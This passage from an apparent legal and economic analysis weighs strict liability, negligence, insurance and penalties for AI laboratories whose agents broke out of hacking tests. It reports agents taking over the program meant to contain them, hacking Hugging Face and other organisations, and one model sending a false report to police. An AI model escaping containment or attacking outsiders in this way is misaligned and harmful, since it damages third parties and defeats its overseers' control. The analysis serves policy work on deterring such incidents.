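The doctrine would be more useful under California's computer-access law, where knowledge is enough. That law also lets a computer's owner sue, has no $5,000 minimum, and expressly covers the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything.

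### Abnormally dangerous activities

If a builder uses dynamite and a rock goes through the neighbour's roof, the builder pays, however careful the work was. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs, states the rule in section 519. Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the harm it causes to other people, their land or their movable goods, even if they took the utmost care. They are liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. A judge weighs them together, and none is decisive alone.

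| Factor in section 520 | Applied to a hacking test | Does it favour strict liability? |
|---|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm | AISI's AI agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs; Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 | Depends on the test |
| A likelihood that the harm will be great | The known harm is modest, but an attack on a hospital or a power company would be far worse | Somewhat |
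| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | A laboratory can test on a network with no connection to the outside | No |
| The activity is not in common usage | Only a small number of companies and institutes do it | Yes |
| The place is inappropriate | Physical location hardly matters, but a machine with open internet access is a bad place for it | Yes for AISI, less so for the others |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Governments and the public want to know what models can do before release | No |

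The third factor would probably decide the case. In January 1979 a tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago. The yard's operator had to spend $981,022.75 on decontamination and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), the Seventh Circuit refused to apply strict liability because the leak happened through somebody's carelessness with the car, not because the chemical had eaten through the tank, and ordinary negligence law could deal with carelessness.

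Anthropic's incidents are very similar, since a proper check would have prevented them, but OpenAI's are less similar. If models become good enough to get through any software barrier, building those barriers carefully will no longer remove the risk. But OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages onto the test machines in advance and given the AI agents no route out. As long as that option exists, a judge can say that care is enough to remove the risk.

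The value of the activity also weakens victims' case for strict liability. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. The rule covers harm to people, land and goods, so victims would again have to argue that a hacked server is damaged property.

England has a related rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. Under this rule, people who bring something likely to do harm onto their land are liable for the damage if it escapes, even if they were not at fault. Modern English courts apply the rule only to extraordinary uses of land that damage somebody else's land, and Australia's High Court absorbed it into negligence in 1994. Someone harmed by an AI agent during a test in Britain or Australia would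 therefore almost certainly have to prove fault.

### Wild animals and dogs

The rule on wild animals is an attractive model for AI agents because it deals with dangerous things that act on their own. Keepers of tigers and elephants are strictly liable for the harm that such animals typically do, even if the particular animal was friendly. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a dog barked at a circus elephant, which chased the dog, knocked down a booth and injured the woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus liable because the law treats elephants as a dangerous species.

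Under the traditional rule, owners of dogs and other domestic animals are strictly liable only if they already knew the animal was dangerous in the way that caused the harm. California and many other states have since made dog owners liable for a first bite.

If the law treats an AI agent like a tiger, every laboratory is liable for the damage its agents do from the first test. If it treats an agent like a dog under the traditional rule, OpenAI would be liable for the attack on Hugging Face, because by 5 July it knew that its agents had taken over the program meant to contain them. Anthropic would not be liable for its break-ins in April, because it noticed nothing until 23 July. AISI had read about other organisations' agents causing harm but had not yet seen its own do so.

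Readers of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post published online soon after the Hugging Face attack, argued about this analogy. One objected that an AI is a machine, and that the law does not apply strict liability to machines that malfunction. The author replied that nobody tells a tractor to plant seeds and then finds that it has broken into the neighbour's shed to steal some. That is a fair description of what OpenAI's AI agents did. But the rules on animals are old and mostly fixed, and a judge would need more than a good comparison to extend them to software, whereas a legislature could do so with one sentence in a statute.

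### Why product liability fits badly

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, accusing the company of releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists violations of product liability law among the claims. Under that law, a business that sells or distributes a defective product is strictly liable if the product injures people or damages their property, whether they are buyers or bystanders. American courts are still deciding whether software is a product.

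OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model that attacked Hugging Face, and never meant to. But the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says a group of state attorneys general accuses the company of carelessness with an experimental model it "released" in July. Whether OpenAI had released the model would decide a product liability case. Even when a model is also on sale, the developer itself is using the copy that does the damage in a test, like a manufacturer whose car crashes on its own test track.

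Anthropic and OpenAI supplied their models to AISI, which looks more like distribution. But AISI had asked for the filters to be off, and it found no harm. JFrog is the only company in the OpenAI incident that had supplied a product to somebody else. It would be odd if strict liability applied to JFrog for its flawed product but not to OpenAI for its dangerous model.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the summer's incidents. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if a company refuses. Axios reports that the directive will make it easier to seek compensation for defective commercial AI software.

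The directive would not help Hugging Face even in a future case, because only individuals can claim under it. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for property they use only for work or data they use even partly for work. Someone who lost family photographs because an AI agent escaped its test environment might have a claim.

The directive is more flexible about release because it can apply once a product is put into service. A business puts a product into service when it first uses it in the EU in the course of commercial activity, even if the product is not on the market. A laboratory in Paris that tested an unreleased model might therefore be covered, though no court has considered the point. The directive does not apply in Britain.

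### Crimes without a guilty mind

Criminal law also has a few strict liability offences. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought, relabelled and resold drugs. Some shipments were mislabelled or too weak, and a jury convicted Dotterweich even though it could not agree on whether to convict the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943 without any proof that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rats in a warehouse in Baltimore. Park, who was fined $250, had a responsible position and could have had the problem fixed.

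This is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and it would suit critics who want to prosecute the head of a laboratory. But it works only because the food and drug statute makes the basic offence a crime without any mental element. Congress deliberately required intent for the hacking offences, and courts are reluctant to remove a mental element from crimes that can carry years in prison. A future law could make it an offence to fail to contain a model under test, with no mental element required and only small fines.

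### Investigations and public lawsuits

Public authorities have mostly turned to consumer protection law, where they do not have to prove a guilty mind. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether the company had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

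California served its subpoena on 30 September. Duball reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta said developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware then opened an investigation of OpenAI, a year after approving the company's conversion to a for-profit structure.

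Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue the hotel company Wyndham for security so poor that hackers got in three times. Wyndham was the victim of those hackers, so a company whose own AI agents did the hacking should be easier to pursue. But the FTC has to show substantial harm to consumers, and most of the known victims are organisations.

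Only California has gone from investigating the Hugging Face attack to suing over it. Its Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to mislead the public, whatever the speaker intended. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That gap is much easier to prove than anyone's state of mind, but it is not conclusive, because a company can stay silent about an incident without saying anything false.

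The $2,500 penalty applies to each defendant, so counting 80 incidents against both OpenAI entities would give $400,000. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost through its practices. But restitution under this law normally means giving back what the defendant took. Hugging Face's clean-up money went on its own staff and systems, not to OpenAI, so Hugging Face might not get it back even if California won everything it asked for.

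The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta, the California Attorney General, argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure and the public at risk, and wants a judge to order changes (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The best-known California precedent concerns lead paint. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for cleaning up old homes, partly because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. Knowledge may therefore matter here after all, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

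Four days before California filed its suit, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), listed under the first plaintiff's name, relies on the same statute as California but asks only for an injunction, which would block further development of the most advanced models. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it cites an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police.

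A private group can sue under this statute only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to deal with the practice. The remedy is the bigger obstacle. A judge who found that the companies had run unsafe tests could order them to contain the tests properly, but most judges would leave to a legislature the decision to stop five companies from building their main product.

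### The case for no-fault liability

Under current law, Hugging Face has a reasonable negligence claim and the victims in Anthropic's incidents have a slightly easier one, but all of them would have to pay lawyers to prove negligence. Some people think the victims shouldn't have to prove fault at all.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys a model should be liable for what it does, as if they had done it themselves. The author argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility for it, because fault rules encourage companies to invest in paperwork that makes them look blameless. The rule would be simple. OpenAI would pay Hugging Face, and Anthropic would pay for its own tests even though they ran in Irregular's environment, so the victims would not have to find out who should have checked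 the connection. AISI would be liable for its test because it deployed the models.

Another argument for strict liability is fairness. The law professor George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should pay for harm, even when they were not at fault, if they imposed a risk on others who imposed no similar risk on them. Drivers endanger each other about equally, so a negligence rule is good enough for most car accidents. Hugging Face, however, was not running hacking agents that might have escaped into OpenAI's systems, so it imposed no similar risk on OpenAI. The California Attorney General has similarly complained that businesses and the public should not bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

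The post proposes applying the rule to criminal law as well, and looking for intent in the AI when an offence requires it. The commenters were right to object. One accepted that a dog's owner should pay for the victim's stitches, but thought it absurd to treat the owner as having bitten somebody on purpose. Another kept asking for a case where existing remedies were inadequate, and did not get a convincing answer. Anthropic's incidents might be such a case, if each company turns out to have reasonably relied on the other. That would justify making somebody pay the victims, but not convicting anybody.

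A civil no-fault rule has problems too. It would not by itself overcome the reluctance to compensate financial loss, so a statute would have to list the costs that victims can recover, as the CFAA does. The statute would also have to define harm carefully. If an AI agent slightly slows down a website, a negligence claim can fail because nobody was careless. Without a fault requirement, only the definition of harm could exclude such cases, and laboratories could face thousands of trivial claims if it were too broad.

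Not every victim would use the rule, either. One commenter suggested that Hugging Face could sue for the cost of hiring forensic experts, but said that technically sophisticated companies prefer to stay on good terms and share information. Hugging Face and OpenAI do business with each other, and a lawsuit over a modest bill might cost Hugging Face more than it won. The small organisations in Anthropic's incidents have less to lose by suing and would benefit more from not having to prove fault.

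Another commenter proposed compulsory insurance, as for cars. That would work well for clean-up bills of the size seen so far, but would be less useful in a disaster. As the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs point out, Anthropic told investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. Even if victims had a right to full compensation without proving fault, they could recover only what the defendant and its insurers could pay.

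## How each rule changes spending on containment

A laboratory that expects to pay compensation for a break-in may be more careful before its next test. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains the standard model of this effect. A company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Each extra dollar reduces that probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Society's expected cost is x + p(x)h, the spending on precautions plus the expected harm. The best level of precaution is the one that makes this sum smallest.

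The company minimises its own cost instead. If it never has to pay for accidents, its only cost is x, so it spends nothing on precautions. If it always pays for the full harm, its cost equals society's, so it chooses the precautions that minimise both.

The economic model assumes a company that knows the risks and cares about money. This describes OpenAI or Anthropic fairly well but describes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) poorly. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that government officials usually respond more to political incentives than to economic ones.

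### An invented test campaign

Suppose a laboratory is planning a series of hacking tests. There is a 2% chance that the AI agents will break into outsiders' systems and do $10 million of harm (all figures here are invented). For $80,000, the laboratory could check that the network is closed and monitor the tests live, which would cut the chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $200,000 to $50,000. The $150,000 saving to society is more than the precautions cost, so the laboratory ought to take them.

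Under strict liability, a company testing an AI agent will spend $80,000 on a containment precaution that cuts its expected liability from $200,000 to $50,000, provided that victims always find out who was responsible. The company expects to pay $130,000 in total with the precaution, compared with $200,000 without it.

But if victims trace only one break-in in three, the laboratory expects to pay $66,667 without the precaution and $96,667 with it ($80,000 for the precaution and $16,667 in expected damages). Leaving the network unchecked saves the laboratory $30,000 but raises the expected harm to outsiders by $150,000.

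If q is the share of break-ins that victims trace, the laboratory breaks even when 200,000q = 80,000 + 50,000q, so q is about 53%. The example ignores any effect that live monitoring may have on q. A victim who traces the break-in but never sues has the same effect as one who never traces it.

Nobody knows the real rate, but it could easily be below 53%. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's review had not noticed the break-ins. Hugging Face did notice, but it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026).

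Suppose instead that the law requires only reasonable care, and courts treat this precaution as reasonable care. A laboratory that takes it pays $80,000 and owes nothing for any break-in that still happens. One that skips it expects to pay $200,000 × q, so the break-even rate is 40%. If victims trace half of all break-ins, the laboratory saves money by taking the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, even though strict liability sounds like the tougher rule. This is because negligence excuses a careful laboratory from paying for the remaining harm.

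| Rule | Share of break-ins traced | Laboratory's expected cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | All | $200,000 | $130,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability | Half | $100,000 | $105,000 | No |
| Strict liability | One in three | $66,667 | $96,667 | No |
| Negligence | All | $200,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Negligence | Half | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
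| Negligence | One in three | $66,667 | $80,000 | No |
| An offence requiring intent | Any | $0 | $80,000 | No |

The break-even rate is 40% if a careless laboratory pays for every break-in that victims trace. But a quarter of those break-ins would have happened even with the precaution. If a court could identify them and refuse damages for them, the careless laboratory would expect to pay only $150,000 × q, and the break-even rate would return to 53%. Shavell thinks courts often lack the information to identify such cases. But AI laboratories keep detailed logs, which might show whether a closed network would have stopped a particular attack.

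When some wrongdoers escape liability, the usual remedy is to increase the damages paid by those who are caught. If victims trace one break-in in three to the laboratory, tripling the damages from $10 million to $30 million makes its expected payment equal to the harm again. Shavell recommends this for a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not for one that does harm in plain view. A court would have to estimate how many break-ins go untraced, which is difficult because nobody can count them.

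Delay could also deter the laboratory from taking the precaution. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes AI developers as being in an existential race for market share. If the laboratory expects to lose $100,000 of business to a competitor while it checks the network, the precaution costs it $180,000, plus $50,000 in expected damages. This $230,000 total is more than the $200,000 it risks paying without the precaution, so it would skip the precaution even if victims traced every break-in. Society loses much less from the delay than the laboratory does, because most of the lost business goes to the competitor.

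### What the other doctrines reward

Some of the other doctrines would let the laboratory protect itself from liability more cheaply. If it were liable only for recklessness, it could spend $5,000 on a written risk assessment concluding that an escape was very unlikely. A court might then conclude that nobody had consciously taken a serious risk, and the laboratory would save $75,000 by skipping the real precaution. Outsiders would still face a 2% chance of a break-in. If an honest assessment found that risk, the laboratory would at least be under pressure to deal with it.

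Krook notes that following accepted professional practice helps a developer answer a charge of recklessness. This gives developers a good incentive if the practice is good. But AISI says open internet access was common in the field, so a laboratory could have copied its competitors and still left the network open.

The one advantage of a recklessness rule over liability for damages is the threat of prison. An engineer who might go to prison for an unsafe test has a strong reason to spend $80,000 of the company's money on making it safe.

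Under the innocent agent doctrine, a laboratory that did not want a break-in is not guilty of a hacking offence that requires intent, whether or not it took the precaution. The doctrine mainly gives laboratories a reason to write clear instructions, since an order to attack only a named practice machine is good evidence of what the testers intended. Insurers may also favour clear instructions. The lawyer Philip James expects them to be wary of fully autonomous AI unless it has detailed instructions about what not to do (Garlick, 2026, *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*).

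Good instructions can also make a test safer. If rewriting them for $2,000 cut the risk from 2% to 1.5%, it would reduce expected harm by $50,000. But under the innocent agent doctrine, the laboratory would have no further reason to close the network.

Vicarious liability affects whom the laboratory hires. Suppose it gives the whole campaign to a contractor with $1 million in assets and is not liable for the contractor's mistakes. The contractor can't lose more than it has, so it expects to lose at most $20,000 by skipping the precaution, and it will not spend $80,000 to avoid that. If the law made the laboratory liable for the contractor's mistakes, the laboratory would insist on the precaution or choose a contractor that already took it.

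Shavell illustrates liability for another party's wrongdoing with a large contractor and a small subcontractor. He says it can also make sense to hold people liable because they control something the wrongdoer needs, as a lender does. A developer has this kind of control over an outside evaluator, because it can refuse to switch off a model's filters until the evaluator shows that the network is closed. Extending liability this way leads to more lawsuits, and Shavell would not hold a homeowner liable for what a delivery truck driver does. But a developer has far more influence over a hacking test than a homeowner has over a truck.

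*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to AI agents and warns that any party the law doesn't hold liable will tend to invest too little in prevention. Making every party liable for a share of the harm can also lead to too little prevention. Suppose that a developer and a contractor, like Anthropic and Irregular, are each strictly liable for half the harm, and that either could take an $80,000 precaution that reduces the total expected harm from $200,000 to $50,000. Without the precaution, each expects to pay $100,000. A company that takes it pays $80,000 plus $25,000 in expected damages, or $105,000. So neither takes it, although together they would save $70,000.

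A negligence rule avoids this if the court decides which company should have checked the network, because that company then faces the whole $200,000. The two companies can also avoid it by contract, and the $70,000 gives them a good reason to agree on who does the check and how to share the cost.

The doctrine of collective knowledge gives a company a reason to pass warnings between teams. Suppose liability is strict, victims trace half of all break-ins, and the people planning the campaign believe the risk is 2%. They will skip the precaution. But another team has seen the AI agents getting online, and the real risk is 4%, which the precaution would cut to 1%. If the planners knew this, they would expect to pay $200,000 without the precaution and $130,000 with it, so they would buy it.

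Strict liability already gives the company a reason to pass the warning to the planners. A rule that depends on what the company knew may not, because the company can benefit from keeping the planners ignorant. Combining what employees knew removes that benefit, so the company may as well make sure the planners are warned. England's senior-manager rule has the opposite effect.

### How many tests to run

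Even with the precaution, each campaign does $50,000 of expected harm. Under negligence the laboratory doesn't pay for that harm, so it has no reason to count it when deciding how many campaigns to run. Shavell made this point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) with the example of a careful driver who goes out on a whim. Careful drivers don't pay for accidents that care could not prevent, so they drive too much. Economists call this the problem of activity levels.

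Courts rarely look at activity levels in negligence cases. If someone hits a pedestrian with an SUV, Weil writes, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court would ask whether a laboratory had closed the network, but probably not whether AISI needed to run its challenge 122 times.

Suppose the invented campaign is worth $100,000 to the laboratory. Under negligence, the laboratory pays $80,000 for the precaution and gains $20,000, so it runs the tests. The full cost including harm is $130,000, so society loses $30,000. Under strict liability, the laboratory would bear that full cost, so it would cancel the campaign.

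But this leaves out everyone else who benefits from testing. Governments may learn about a dangerous capability from the results, or other laboratories may use them to contain their own models. If those benefits are worth $60,000, the campaign is worth $160,000 in total and should go ahead. The laboratory still wouldn't run it under strict liability, because it has to pay for harm to outsiders but can't charge them for the benefits.

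In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes that developers pay for the harm they cause and receive a separate subsidy for the benefits. With a $60,000 grant, the laboratory would run the campaign and still buy the precaution, since the grant would be the same with or without it. This is better than excusing the laboratory from damages, which would also weaken its reason to be careful. It is hard to know how much a test is worth to the public, especially as a laboratory may keep the most useful results secret. A government could at least make publication a condition of the grant.

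### Harm that a company cannot pay for

The contractor with $1 million illustrates what economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Under strict liability, a company in the example needs at least $5.33 million in assets before it has enough financial reason to take the precaution, even if victims trace every break-in. It needs only $4 million under negligence. These figures assume that the $80,000 comes from a separate budget. The special companies that *How to Count AIs* proposes for AI agents could have the same problem.

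The biggest developers can easily pay $10 million. Trout also considered a bill of $20 billion, which seemed to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. It might have bankrupted OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, although Trout thought both might be able to raise more money from investors. No company could pay for an accident that killed a million people.

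Weil's solution is to make companies pay punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using this AI carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The company would pay for the risk before a catastrophe happened, because afterward the company or the courts might no longer exist.

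Suppose each break-in in the invented campaign also had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. This adds $10 million of expected harm per break-in, so Weil would double the damages to $20 million. If victims traced one in three break-ins, the laboratory would expect to pay $133,333 without the precaution and $113,333 with it, so it would now take the precaution.

Current law is a serious obstacle to using punitive damages this way. Weil acknowledges that they normally require malice or recklessness, and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and the ratio in the drug trial is 200 to one. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness.

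The proposal also depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they would do little about the most extreme risks. The incidents of 2026 are mildly encouraging, since OpenAI alone had notified 100 third parties by the end of September and nobody had reported a catastrophe. But a jury would have to decide how close the Hugging Face attack came to being a catastrophe. The AI agents in that attack were targeting a test's scoring system, which suggests that it did not come very close, though agents with the same skills and a different task could do far more damage.

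A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, takes the opposite approach. It would make developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A $10 million break-in would normally fall outside the bill, so the laboratory would have no additional reason to check that its network prevents ordinary break-ins. The bill would also apply mainly to the harms that companies are least able to pay for.

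A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies jointly cover any catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't pay. Anthropic, for example, would then have a financial reason to worry about OpenAI's containment. Competitors may not be very good at inspecting each other, but they would understand the technology better than most regulators.

The government could instead charge for the risk in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay fees to the government based on experts' estimates of the risk. For the invented campaign, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $200,000 without the precaution and $50,000 with it. The laboratory would take the precaution even if victims never traced a break-in to the laboratory, and even if it could not have paid the damages. But the government would have to know each campaign's risk beforehand,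 and laboratories run the tests partly to learn what it is.

### Would insurers insist on the precaution?

A fully insured laboratory doesn't pay for the losses from a break-in, so its incentive to prevent one depends on the premium. If the insurer can see whether the laboratory takes the precaution, a fair premium is $200,000 without it and $50,000 with it, and the laboratory takes it. If the insurer can't see, the premium is the same either way, and the laboratory saves $80,000 by skipping the precaution. The insurer could make the laboratory bear part of each $10 million loss, but the laboratory's share would have to be at least $5.33 million to make the precaution worthwhile.

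Cybersecurity insurers have struggled to assess their customers' precautions. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry. Companies that improved their security often got no discount. Insurers also had little data, because most victims did not have to report attacks, and the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult to insure.

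They are probably right about AI in general, but some precautions in these tests are easier to verify. An insurer could require an independent check that the test machines can't reach the internet, and get a fairly clear answer. It would be much harder to tell whether the person monitoring the logs was paying attention.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more optimistic and credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two older successes. Fire insurers founded the association that writes many American fire codes, and car insurers paid for the crash-test ratings that influenced car design. Fires and car crashes are common, though, so insurers could learn which precautions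 worked.

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI-related damage. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly could get only about $300 million of cover. These amounts would easily cover the damage from the hypothetical break-in, but not from a disaster.

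Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, and bar them from deploying any model they could neither insure nor set aside enough capital to cover. This would work better for released models than for tests, because an insurer needs to know what a model can do before setting a price, and finding that out requires running the dangerous tests.

Strict liability could also make insurance more expensive for the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this extra cost could exceed the safety benefit. The objection seems weaker for victims like Hugging Face, which were not buying anything from the test and might not pay the laboratory's premiums.

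### Does liability make people more careful?

The best evidence comes from driving, and it is mixed. Shavell suspects that lawsuits have little effect on drivers, who already fear injury and prosecution. But Cummins, Phillips and Weiss compared American states between 1982 and 1994 and found that no-fault insurance, which replaces many lawsuits over car accidents with claims from drivers' own insurers, was associated with more fatal accidents. If the threat of being sued affects even drivers, who risk their own lives, it may have more effect on a laboratory, whose staff are in no physical danger when an AI agent breaks into someone else's server.

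The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law has pushed companies towards stronger testing and controls in computer security. This is consistent with the failures that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because a company may improve its security to avoid lawsuits even if its insurer offers no discount.

Lawsuits are expensive, however. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. In the invented campaign, the precaution saves society $70,000 after its own cost, and a break-in still happens in 0.5% of campaigns. If every break-in led to a lawsuit, the system would be worth having as long as each suit cost less than $14 million in total. At a dollar for every dollar awarded, a suit with a $10 million award would cost $10 million, which is below that limit. But this saving counts in the system's favor only if the laboratory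 takes the precaution because it could be sued.

It is hard to establish whether legal rules change what real laboratories spend on containment. Anthropic promised stricter checks on its vendors before any court had ordered it to pay anything. AISI is introducing live monitoring even though it is generally immune from prosecution and found no harm that anyone could sue over. Both acted just after having to admit publicly that their AI agents had attacked strangers, and embarrassment may have influenced them more than the law did.

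## Whether liability discourages looking and telling

The $80,000 precaution in the invented test campaign includes live monitoring, which can stop a break-in but also leaves a record of the break-ins it fails to stop. A victim's lawyers can use that record. The law professor Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that this can make corporate liability backfire. If a company has to pay for every wrong by its staff that comes to light, the evidence from watching them closely may cost it more than the prevention saves, so it may decide to watch less.

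Suppose victims would trace only one in three break-ins on their own, but monitoring makes discovery certain. Under strict liability, the careful laboratory pays $80,000 for monitoring and expects to pay $50,000 in damages, for a total of $130,000. The careless laboratory, which does not monitor, expects to pay $66,667 in damages. Monitoring would save the laboratory money only if victims traced more than 65% of break-ins on their own. If monitoring produced no evidence, that threshold would be about 53%.

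Raising the damages doesn't necessarily help. If courts tripled them for everyone, the careful laboratory would expect to pay $230,000 and the careless one $200,000. If victims trace fewer than a quarter of break-ins, no increase is large enough. Even though the careful laboratory's AI agents break in only a quarter as often, it would pay damages more often than the careless one, so every increase would widen the gap between their expected payments.

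Forgiving a laboratory that monitors its tests and reports what it finds would lower its cost to $80,000, which is still more than the $66,667 cost to a laboratory that doesn't report. To make reporting less expensive than not reporting, the law would also have to multiply the cost of unreported break-ins by more than 1.2, to over $12 million for each one traced.

| Rule | Laboratory that monitors and reports | Laboratory that does neither | Which is cheaper? |
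|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $10 million per traced break-in | $130,000 | $66,667 | Not looking |
| Everyone pays $30 million | $230,000 | $200,000 | Not looking |
| Reporters pay nothing, others $10 million | $80,000 | $66,667 | Not looking |
| Reporters pay nothing, others $15 million | $80,000 | $100,000 | Looking |
| Reporters pay $10 million, others $30 million | $130,000 | $200,000 | Looking |

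### Mixed regimes

The last row is close to what Arlen and Kraakman recommend in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They separate preventive measures, such as locks and approval procedures, from policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting. Strict liability encourages prevention well, because the company usually knows better than a court which measures are worth taking. But it can discourage policing, because policing makes the company more likely to have to pay. So a laboratory under strict liability would willingly check that its network is closed, but might hesitate to read the transcripts afterwards.

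They propose setting high penalties and reducing them for companies that monitor and report. Those companies would still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. Detection is certain for the careful laboratory in the example, so it would pay the actual harm of $10 million.

Under full forgiveness, as under a negligence rule, careful laboratories don't pay for the harm their tests still cause, so they have too little reason to limit how many tests they run. This arrangement avoids that problem.

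The arrangement is harder to run than plain strict liability because somebody has to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman were also writing about employees who break the law deliberately and hide it. Monitoring deters such employees because they fear getting caught and losing their jobs or liberty. An AI agent has neither to lose, but monitoring it still helps because staff can stop the run or retrain the model. Even under strict liability, live monitoring can therefore save a company more than it costs by preventing harm. Liability discourages reading old transcripts more, because doing so can't prevent a break-in that has already happened, although Anthropic found its incidents that way.

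### Deliberate ignorance

The doctrine of wilful blindness can apply to companies that refuse to look, but it is narrow. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a case about a copied deep fryer, the Supreme Court set two conditions for it. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so recklessness or negligence is not enough.

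A laboratory that decides at the start of the year not to pay for monitoring meets neither condition, because it has no particular break-in to suspect. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, a company might have met both if it had run similar tests, expected the transcripts to show break-ins and ordered its staff not to open them, but probably not if it had just never got round to opening them. The doctrine therefore does little about the decision that worried Arlen, which a company makes before anything has gone wrong.

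Hiding a known incident is much riskier. In 2016 hackers took data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber at the time. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission and of concealing a felony.

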